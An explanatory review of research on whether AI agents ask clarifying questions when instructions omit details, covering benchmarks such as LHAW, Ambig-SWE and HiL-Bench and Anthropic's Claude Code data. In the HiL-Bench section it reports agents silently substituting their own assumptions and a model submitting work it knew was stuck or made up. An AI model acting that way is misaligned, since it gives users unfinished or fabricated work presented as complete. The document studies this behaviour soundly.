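An agent that recognises an unclear instruction may still not ask, or may ask and then use the answer badly. To test the whole process, researchers take a task with a known solution, remove a detail from the instruction, and see whether the agent gets the detail from the user and completes the task.

### How researchers build the tests

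Suppose the task is to email the third-quarter report to Sam Lee, and a program checks afterwards that Lee received it. The researchers delete "Lee" from the instruction and give the surname to a language model that plays the user. They run the agent with the full instruction, with the shortened one and no way to ask, and with the shortened one and a tool for questioning the simulated user. The run with the full instruction shows whether the agent can do the task at all. When the surname is missing and the agent can't ask, it succeeds only if it guesses the surname or finds it elsewhere.

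*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple version of this design. It removes words such as "black" and "leather" from shopping tasks, leaving only the type of product and the price limit, and turns household tasks into instructions such as "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asks for clarification, the test reveals the whole original goal, so a vague question works as well as a precise one.

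The main measure is the success rate in each condition. From these rates, researchers can calculate the share of the lost performance that asking recovers:

R = (success with questions − success without) / (success with full instruction − success without)

In *LHAW*, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of a set of tool tasks with full instructions, 47% when details were missing, and 78% when details were missing but it could ask. Asking recovered 31 of the 53 percentage points it had lost, or 58%. Some papers instead report an agent's score with asking as a share of its full-instruction score. That gives a higher figure here, 78%, but an agent that never asked would still get 47%.

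Researchers also count how many questions an agent asks, since an agent that asks twenty may finish the task and still waste the user's time. They need to include some tasks with clear instructions, to check whether agents ask questions when they don't need to.

The choice of which detail to remove also matters, because agents can guess some details. In *LHAW*, a language model divides the instruction into pieces and scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much the task depends on it and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers delete the pieces that matter most and are hardest to guess, then have agents attempt the task several times from the shortened instruction, without asking questions. *LHAW* classifies the gap as critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed and the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably reach the same correct result.

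Sometimes deleting a detail produces a different task that is still clear. "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes a request for all users, and an agent that carries it out has done nothing wrong. When every attempt ends in the same unexpected result, *LHAW* checks whether the deletion has created a new task in this way. *LHAW* made 233 shortened versions of 13 office tasks. Of these, 146 were missing a critical detail, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks.

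Vague instructions can be harder for agents than instructions with details deleted. In tests, when the instructions said "the file" instead of giving its name, agents often made a wrong assumption confidently, whereas a missing phrase sometimes alerted them to the gap.

### A bug report without its details

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 500 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents. OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to summarise each report too abstractly for an agent to solve the problem from the summary alone. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report, the developers' discussion and a list of the files that needed changing. When these didn't contain the answer to an agent's question, it said it didn't have the information.

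One summary describes a method that fails when it receives bytes (raw data) in Python 3, while a similar method handles both bytes and text. The summary doesn't name the failing method, so an agent that can't ask has to search the project for it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked for the method's name and an example of an input that failed. The user named `Header.fromstring`, which saved the agent a search. The user had no specific example and said only that the input should contain the full header data as bytes, which added little.

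In the first experiment, the instructions told agents that the user was holding back details and required them to ask for those details in no more than three exchanges. The experiment therefore measured how well agents used the answers, not whether they would have asked without being told to. All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked questions than when they didn't, but significantly fewer than when they had the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report score. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

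The abstract reports an improvement of up to 74% over agents that couldn't ask. This gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20% to about 35%. The 80% figure is a share of the full-report score, although one passage describes it as a share of the performance gap. These models therefore recovered less than 80% of what they had lost.

A second experiment tested whether agents asked at the right times. Each agent received either the full report or the summary, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, the moderate prompt told it to check carefully that it had everything, and the strong prompt told it that its success depended on having all the details.

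| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

*Percentage of summaries / percentage of full reports about which the agent asked a question, calculated from the error rates in Vijayvargiya and colleagues.*

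Llama asked about nearly everything once the prompt encouraged questions, and Qwen never asked. DeepSeek asked less often as the encouragement grew stronger. With the strongest prompt, Sonnet 4 asked about many more of the summaries and fewer of the full reports. Haiku also got better at telling the two apart, but it asked about only a third of the summaries.

The gaps should have been easy to notice. On average, only 18% of the words in a full report appeared in its summary, and the median summary kept 3% of the names and similar details. But the experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, because models that don't ask early rarely recover. An agent that read the code for five turns and then asked a good question would count as not having asked. This may have counted against the Claude Sonnet models, which tended to explore the code first and then ask about what they couldn't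 find.

When agents had to ask, that habit reduced the number of questions. Sonnet 4 asked 4.0 questions per problem and Qwen asked 6.0, but they learned about the same amount, as measured by how much the answers changed what the agent had been told. DeepSeek asked about code details that someone reporting a bug would be unlikely to know. Llama asked about known workarounds, which the user had no information about.

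Some models asked for information and then didn't use it. When Qwen got the locations of the files to change, it often searched the project and found the same files again. It solved 52% of the problems where it had asked for the locations and 55% of the others. DeepSeek solved 13% of the problems where it had asked for them and 5% of the others. The two groups of problems may have differed in difficulty, so the locations may not have caused either difference. Asking questions didn't reduce the number of steps either. Qwen took about 65 steps whether or not it asked, while Sonnet 4 took 75 when it asked and 65 when it didn't.

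The paper gives inconsistent overall success rates for its two newest models, Sonnet 4 and Qwen. The text reports 42% to 46% when they could ask, but the table that separates problems by file location implies about 62% for Sonnet 4 and 55% for Qwen, so the comparison between the two models is unreliable.

Models may also have seen the solutions in training. Vijayvargiya and colleagues mention this possibility and describe a case in which Qwen used its knowledge of internet standards to fill in a missing rule about two-digit years. A model that remembers the answer doesn't need to ask, so memorisation makes questions look less valuable than they would be on new work.

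### Other kinds of gap

*QuestBench* (2025) tests only whether a model can choose the right question. Each problem lacks exactly one fact. For example, if Ana has twice as many apples as Ben and the problem is to find how many Ana has, the right question is how many Ben has, not what the apples cost. With no examples to follow, OpenAI's o1-preview chose the right question for 91% of school maths problems but only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched it on maths but scored only 30% on logic and 8% on planning. These models are old, but the contrast still suggests that a model may know it needs to ask and be unable to work out which fact it needs.

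In *UserBench* (2025), the agent plans travel for a simulated user who describes the basic trip but not their preferences. The user reveals a preference when the agent asks about that aspect of the trip, but only indirectly. Someone who wants a direct flight might say that they always lose their bags when they change planes. If the agent makes no progress for a fixed number of turns, the user volunteers a preference at random. Agents can therefore succeed by waiting, so it is important to count the preferences they learned by asking.

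Search agents can also misidentify something partway through a chain of searches. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, researchers at Tencent and Tsinghua University built DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese research tasks with 463 ambiguous points. At these points, a description may fit several people, periods or ranking criteria, or contain a factual error. If the agent asks a useful question, the simulated user gives it a prepared clue. When the eleven models tested were not warned about ambiguity, the best, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, reached the right final answer in 43.1% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 40.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 39.8% and Qwen3.6 Max in 12.3%. Searching again often gave worse results than guessing.

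ProactiveBench tests models on images, such as a photograph of an object hidden behind blocks. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* reports that accuracy on one group of these images fell from 98.3% when the objects were visible to 8.2% when they were hidden. The models could have asked the user to move the blocks, but few of the 22 did.

ProactiveBench also tested whether the models that seemed to ask understood what they were asking for. It replaced the useful requests among the options with absurd ones, such as asking to rewind the video when the task was to interpret a sketch. One model chose the useful requests 37% of the time and the absurd ones 49% of the time, so counting its requests would have greatly overstated how well it recognised the problem. Few other tests include such a check.

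### What agents recover on longer tasks

*LHAW* contains 285 shortened tasks, each with one or two pieces of information missing. They come from three existing tests: tool tasks that take a few steps, code repair, and office work in a simulated company.

| Tasks | Model | Full instruction | Unclear, no questions | Unclear, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
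| Tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| Tools | Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |
| Code repair | GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| Code repair | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 |
| Code repair | Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0 |
| Office | GPT-5.2 | 62 | 34 | 40 | 87 |
| Office | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 29 | 35 | 79 |
| Office | Gemini 3 Flash | 69 | 32 | 36 | 32 |

*Percentages from LHAW. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds.*

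On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, recovering 55% and 67% of their losses respectively, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. On the office tasks, both models usually asked but recovered only about a quarter of the loss. In code repair, GPT-5.2 was the only one of the three models that asked often, and the only one that improved.

GPT-5.2's 91% is higher than its score with full instructions, but the two figures cover different numbers of tasks, and the scores are noisy. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's average score for partial progress on code repair was 7 points higher when it had a tool for asking questions, even though it never used the tool. Differences of this size can therefore arise by chance.

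*LHAW* also divides the gain by the number of questions. This measure rewards agents for asking only when the answer is likely to help, but an agent can score well by asking one excellent question and skipping several necessary ones. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question but improved by less than 5 points.

The researchers then changed what the prompt told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When the prompt said that the user was with the agent, waiting to answer, the model asked 266 questions over 300 attempts at the tool tasks, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, the model asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions in the first case added only 8.9 points, less than half the gain per question in the second. The model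 evidently still asked many of its more useful questions when it had reason to ask fewer.

### Several gaps that appear during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) argue in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that earlier tests were too simple because they usually contained a single gap that was visible from the start. Each of their 300 tasks contains three to five gaps, which they call blockers. Half the tasks involve repairing code and half involve writing SQL database queries. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions. In one task, the user wants to count "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. In another, the user asks for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

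Agents find many of the blockers only after they start work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but couldn't inspect the databases, it asked questions about 11% of the blockers. With normal access, it asked questions about 61% of them.

Human reviewers checked each task in five or six rounds. A missing detail counts as a blocker only if an agent can't find it in its files or guess it, so standard choices such as three retries don't qualify. Reference models could succeed in at most 5% of attempts without asking questions, and at least one model had to come close to 90% when given all the answers.

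To measure how well agents ask, Trinh and colleagues combine two numbers. Precision is the share of questions that address a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers the agent resolves by asking. Their score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its score is 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two would be 44%.

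| Model | Code repair solved | Database queries solved | All tasks solved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 27 | 29 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 39 | 27 | 36 | 50 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 39 | 24 | 40 | 49 | 44 |
| GLM-5.1 | 9 | 33 | 21 | 23 | 42 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 35 | 20 | 39 | 48 | 43 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 29 | 15 | 62 | 29 | 40 |
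| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 53 | 25 | 34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 19 | 28 | 23 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1 | 14 | 7 | 41 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2 | 5 | 4 | 56 | 18 | 28 |

*Percentages when agents could ask, from Trinh and colleagues. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.*

For comparison, the four models in the main experiment solved 86 to 91% of the database tasks and 67 to 85% of the code repairs when they had all the information. GPT-5.5's overall lead is too small to mean much, since Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the online leaderboard for the test, gives Opus 4.7's score a margin of about 5 points either way. The difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is much larger. GPT-5.5 asked about twice as many of the blockers, and the same share of its questions were relevant. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Two of them,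 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked more often than the other models in PersonaCUABench, the test of computer-use agents described earlier, so the scores in this table may understate how well current agents do.

Success rates are also low partly because the test requires an agent to resolve every blocker in a task, and the average database task has four. If Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of resolving each blocker, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to its actual success rate of 39%. Recall is therefore a better measure than success rate of how often an agent notices missing information, although a user who needs finished work will care more about success.

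Some of the failures would be hard for a user to notice. When GPT-5.4 was asked to find mentorship badges in a database, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it used a column for economic resilience to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the column didn't exist according to the documentation.

Trinh and colleagues also report that Opus 4.6 recognised it was stuck but submitted its work anyway in 45% of the failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. This figure comes from 20 database runs in which it had no way to ask. In another 20 where it could ask, it did the same in 40%, which is better evidence that recognising a problem doesn't always lead the model to ask about it.

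### The same model in different software

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that supplies its tools and standing instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran *HiL-Bench* tasks in commercial coding products. With default settings, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 3% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex solved 7%, compared with 27% and 29% in the research harness. In the research harness, the agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when the files don't contain the answer. The commercial products have their own tools for asking, but some products strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent has begun to write code.

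The researchers then gave the agents a tool for asking questions and told them that they must ask and would fail if they didn't. Codex's success rate rose to 53%, and it asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5. Claude Code improved only to 12%. It responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code, and its best result was 15%.

The jump in Codex's score is evidence that GPT-5.5 can ask useful questions when its instructions push it to, but not that developers should adopt those instructions. Every *HiL-Bench* task has gaps that the agent can't fill by itself, so the benchmark can measure the benefits of a rule that forces the agent to ask, but not the drawbacks. On ordinary tasks, an agent that isn't allowed to infer anything from existing code would ask many questions it could have answered by reading a file.

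Changes in set-up affect results on other tests too. On *LHAW*'s office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 87% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. Gulati and colleagues used a selection of the same tasks and found rates of 52%, 23% and 0%. The models ranked in the same order, but neither set of percentages is a fixed property of the models.

*AM-Bench* (2026) runs several models in several harnesses on the same 48 tasks, each under seven conditions that vary what the instruction leaves out. It finds that the models' rankings change depending on whether they are compared by how much of the work they complete, how many tasks they succeed at, or how consistent they are when they repeat a task.

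### Simulated and real users

The simulated users in these tests answer at once, always have the missing detail and never get tired of questions. They are also unhelpful in ways that most people aren't. In *HiL-Bench*, a language model compares each question with a list of blockers. If the question matches one, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". Broad questions get this reply too, although a colleague might have given a useful answer.

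The matching also rejects some relevant questions. In a check against human labels, it accepted 91% of them. If its errors are independent, an agent that asks four relevant questions will have at least one rejected about 31% of the time, and will then have to rephrase it or give up. Trinh and colleagues chose this design because it gives the same judgement every time and keeps the user from improvising. They also added phrasings to the list when the matching rejected too many relevant questions for a task.

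A question in *HiL-Bench* can resolve only one blocker, even if it covers several. *LHAW*'s language-model judge also counts compound questions as a fault, and they were the most common fault it found. Both rules discourage agents from putting several questions in one message, though doing so can save a real user time, as the earlier calculations showed.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. They say that they limited the number of exchanges and kept them to the task, and that their goal was to supply information in a controlled way, not to imitate people. This defence is reasonable for a test of whether agents can use answers, but weaker if the results are used to predict how much an agent will gain from asking questions at work, where the user may reply an hour later or misremember the detail.

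*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reported that few studies had directly compared simulated users with real ones. Two larger comparisons have since appeared, both based on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models acting as users with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The models behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start and objected less when the conversation went wrong. These differences could change how often the agent succeeded. The models also often rated the agent more generously than people did.

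When users volunteer more at the start, the agent has less to ask, so tests with such users may miss the cases where asking matters most. The tests described here avoid part of this problem because the researchers set the first instruction. But a simulated user usually won't give a careless answer to a third question after answering two, as a real person might.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Simulations underestimated the agent's success rate on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An agent's lead of a few points in a test with one simulated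 user may therefore disappear with another, or with real users.

Neither study removed details from instructions to see whether agents would ask, so they don't show how much scores on *LHAW* or *HiL-Bench* would change with people. A 9-point error couldn't explain the large differences, such as the one between 29% with questions and over 80% with full information, but the ranking of models with similar scores is much less certain.

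The details missing from the summaries may also be more important than those people usually leave out. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real bug reports that annotators had judged underspecified. The real reports contained more code, error messages, links and steps for reproducing the problem. They note that some real reports are just as vague as the summaries, including one that says little more than that a mathematical function needs a plain-text display. They didn't test agents on the real reports because nobody had written down the complete instructions, so a simulated user would have had no correct answer to give.

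*HiL-Bench* excludes any missing detail an experienced programmer could guess, which rules out most of the small gaps in ordinary instructions. It can measure how often agents fail to ask when they need to, but not how often they would be right to guess. *LHAW* is more balanced because it also includes tasks where agents reliably fill the gap themselves. On those tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.22 questions per attempt when the user was the busy executive. It asked an average of 0.99 questions when the missing detail was critical and the user was waiting to help.

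## How often models ask, and why they assume

The instructions in the previous section's tests have gaps that an agent usually can't fill by itself. Many everyday instructions have no such gaps, so a model that rarely asks may still handle most of them well. To see how often models ask outside such tests, researchers have compared them with people in recorded conversations, and Anthropic has analysed how its coding agent works with users.

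### Questions in recorded conversations

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compares a model with people who had the same opportunities to ask. It uses 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people offered emotional support, taught English or asked for donations. Wherever the supporter, teacher or fundraiser had written a message, GPT-3.5 received the conversation up to that point and wrote its own. GPT-4 then labelled both the model's message and the person's.

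A message counted as clarification if it checked the meaning of something the other person had said. In one lesson, a student described being the leader of the class, like a president or mayor, and the teacher asked whether that was like a head girl. GPT-3.5 instead replied that leading a class was a big responsibility. Questions that sought new information, such as whether someone was happy about a new job, counted as follow-ups.

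| Conversations | Clarification, people | Clarification, GPT-3.5 | Follow-ups, people | Follow-ups, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1 | 0 | 27.9 | 10.8 |
| English lessons | 3.8 | 0.6 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| Persuasion | 0.3 | 0 | 8.2 | 1.7 |

*Percentage of the helper's messages, from Shaikh and colleagues.*

GPT-3.5 almost never asked for clarification, but people didn't ask often either. In the English lessons, the model's rate was 85% lower than the teachers', a gap of about three questions per 100 messages. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model. Teachers and supporters ask questions for reasons that don't apply to an agent with a task to finish. For example, a teacher may want the student to practise explaining.

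In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues studied real requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and from logs of Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person plays an assistant helping another. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each turn.

The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and their users did so in 6%. The abstract reports that models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, but those humans were the users, not people doing the model's job. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns. The tasks differ, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that models clarify less often than human assistants.

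Rates this low are also sensitive to labelling errors. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly labelled 1% of turns as clarification, half of the models' 2% would be mistakes. Its labels matched the researchers' own reasonably well overall on a sample of 108 messages.

The difference was bigger for follow-up questions. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the models did, but in MultiWOZ they asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Follow-ups can also settle an unclear instruction. "Which Sam?" would probably count as clarification because it checks what the user meant, while "Should I send it as a PDF?" might count as a follow-up because it asks for something new. The researchers often disagreed at first about which was which. The 2% figure therefore leaves out some questions about what the user wants.

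Instead of asking, the models often gave more than the user had requested, doing so in 45% of their turns compared with 5% for the human assistants. A chatbot can sometimes avoid asking this way, for example by explaining how to do something on both Windows and a Mac. But an agent can't handle the Sam instruction by emailing both people.

Users of the two AI services also reworded requests or corrected misunderstandings more often. The two rates added up to about 23% of their turns, compared with 7% in MultiWOZ. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions began with the user retrying a request from the previous half hour. These figures are evidence that models often miss what people want, but a clarifying question wouldn't have prevented every miss. Some users were asking for things the model couldn't do, and others may have worked out what they wanted only after seeing a reply.

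### When the missing details arrive later

A wrong guess does less harm if the model drops it once the user supplies the facts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this by splitting complete instructions into fragments. One of the instructions was a maths problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals at most one more fact per turn.

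A model that has been given the target and the rate, but not told that 8 snowballs melt every hour, may answer "three hours". With the melting, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so the right answer is five hours, and the model has to abandon its first answer once it gets this information.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, using 600 instructions for six kinds of task. They also gave the models all the fragments at once as a list, to check whether the rewording made the tasks harder.

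| Task | Full instruction | All fragments in one message | Fragments over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

*Average scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a scale from 0 to 100, from Laban and colleagues.*

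Every model did worse when the details came over several turns, with an average relative drop of 39%. The paper also describes a drop from 90% to 65%, which is a relative drop of only 28%, so the two figures must come from different ways of averaging the results. Models given the list of fragments kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Failure to ask explains only part of the loss. The caption and summary tasks required an answer at every turn, so a model couldn't wait for more information. In the other tasks, a model could ask or discuss the problem first, but it had no indication that more information was coming.

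Laban and colleagues looked for signs that early guesses persisted. In the code and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they first did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since the timing was up to the models and they may have answered early on the problems that were hardest for them. Correct programs were also 27% longer when the details had arrived over several turns, perhaps because the models kept code they had written for an earlier interpretation of the task.

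Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the simulated user repeated everything in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the list of fragments with no earlier conversation. It had all the facts in one message in the last two cases, so the earlier turns evidently made it do worse.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the main comparison with newer models. Splitting the instruction lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna by 13.7 points and xAI's Grok 4.5 by 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. The problem remains, although the two newer models lost less than the three older or smaller ones in the study.

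They then tested whether a model's own earlier replies caused the lower scores. They replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages as they were, and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, a small gain compared with the average drop of about 19 points from splitting the instruction. In a smaller sample, filler as long as the original replies worked equally well, so the gain didn't come from shortening the conversation.

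The average effect is small because large gains and losses partly cancel out. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points for calling software functions and fell by 13 for writing code. Blanking the early replies also removes some useful work and makes some of the user's messages hard to interpret, such as a "yes" without the question it answers. The experiment therefore probably understates the harm from bad guesses alone.

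Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and blanked one reply at a time. In 64% of the conversations, blanking at least one of the replies led to an improvement. Some of these improvements were probably luck, because when the researchers repeated 60 of the changes with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the loss to the simulated users, who never object to a wrong assumption. A person who heard "three hours" would probably reply that this is wrong because the snowballs melt. The simulated user may just mention the melting, and a model could take that to mean the rest of its answer was fine. This is a good reason to doubt that the loss would be the same size with real people.

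Liu and colleagues also argue that more capable models can't solve the problem, because the information they need isn't in the conversation. That is true at the first turn but not at the last, when the simulated user has revealed everything. To support their argument, they cite a relative loss of about 60% across models of all sizes, but that figure appears to be the share of performance the models kept in the original study, not the share they lost.

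### How often Claude Code stops to ask

These experiments and chat logs involve models that mostly write text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines about 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 with Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs programs.

Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped more often than users interrupted it, and its stops increased faster with complexity than their interruptions did. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is all the agent's work from start to stop. These percentages aren't comparable with the 2% for chatbots, because one Claude Code turn can involve many actions and chances to ask.

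| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The user's preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | A fact about the software |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user's meaning |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The means to continue |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | Permission |

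*Common reasons from Anthropic. The last column is an interpretation.*

Only 13% of Claude Code's stops dealt with vague or incomplete requests. The share rises to 48% if offering a choice also counts as asking what the user wants. Even then, more than half of the stops were not clarifying questions, so counting every stop overstates how often Claude Code asks about unclear instructions.

Anthropic suggests that Claude shows some awareness of uncertainty by asking more often on complex tasks, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The increase is weaker evidence of awareness than it seems, because complex tasks can also leave more details open. If a complex task has ten times as many open details as a simple one, an agent that asks twice as often is asking about a much smaller share of them.

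The interruptions only partly show what the agent missed. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them and changed the requirements in 5%. Claude Code might have avoided some of the first group by asking, but others presumably corrected ordinary coding mistakes. A rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean more misunderstandings. Experienced users were about twice as likely as new ones to let the agent work without approving each action, so they had more reason to step in later.

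All the data come from one company, and the data on questions come from one product that people use overwhelmingly for software. Claude classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them to check. Claude Code also has a planning mode that may prompt questions, so the figures depend on the product as well as the model. An agent that books travel or handles email, for users who can't read its work as easily as programmers read code, could ask questions at a very different rate.

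### Why models assume

One explanation for silent assumptions is preference training, in which a rater sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. If one reply is a finished email and the other is "Which Sam?", the rater may prefer the email, because the benefit of the question appears only a turn later. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that guessing is a rational strategy for a model whose training rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies.

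Shaikh and colleagues found some support for this in UltraFeedback, a set of paired replies that developers use for such training. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones, but the replies with questions may have been worse in other ways. UltraFeedback is also synthetic, so it is weak evidence about human raters.

They then trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on these preferences and tested ten versions saved during training. As training continued, the model's choice of when to ask for clarification agreed less and less with people's, but it didn't ask for it less often. Clarification made up 0.5% of its messages before this training and 0.9% after, a difference well within the margin of error, while follow-ups fell from 20% to 16%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that preference training can make models ask questions at worse times, but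 not that it makes them ask for clarification less often. Applying either claim to current models is conjecture, especially since Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks.

Agents also practise on tasks where they have no one to ask. Suppose a coding agent in training is rewarded only if its code passes tests. Guessing a missing detail earns the reward 60% of the time, while stopping to ask never does, because there is no user to answer. Over many such tasks, the agent would learn to guess. This is a plausible explanation for how current models behave, but it is still conjecture. The training experiment by Suri and colleagues, described earlier, showed that different rewards can improve a small model's decisions about when to ask, but not that the usual rewards had caused it to guess. To test that, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same incomplete tasks,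 give only one of them a user who answers, and compare how often they ask on new tasks.

Benchmarks could have a similar effect if they score only whether the agent completes the task. When the instructions are complete, a question can't raise the score, and an agent that stops to wait for an answer may fail. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model could therefore favour the ones that ask least. Of the five models Li and colleagues tested, Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions but didn't have the smallest loss when details arrived gradually, which a developer who looked only at the first score would miss. But no experiment has varied the benchmark and observed how the resulting model behaves, so the effect on asking is also conjectural.

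The evidence is much better for system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. In the *HiL-Dynamics* experiment described earlier, Codex asked far more questions once it had a tool for asking and orders to use it. An instruction to keep working without stopping could presumably make a model ask less, but the experiment didn't test that.

A model that asks more questions doesn't necessarily ask better ones. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary in the emotional support conversations, its follow-ups rose from 11% of messages to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%. Its requests for clarification rose from zero to 1.2%, but it agreed with people about where to make them slightly less than chance would predict. Prompts that demand persistence don't fully explain why models guess, because the models in the experiments by Laban and colleagues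 had no such prompt and still often answered before they had the facts.

The last explanation is that models don't detect that information is missing. Shaikh and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving GPT-4o-mini only a user's message and having it predict whether the user would later correct, clarify or build on the reply. It did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. A small Llama model they trained for this reached only 0.61. Neither model could see the reply the user was reacting to, which made the prediction harder.

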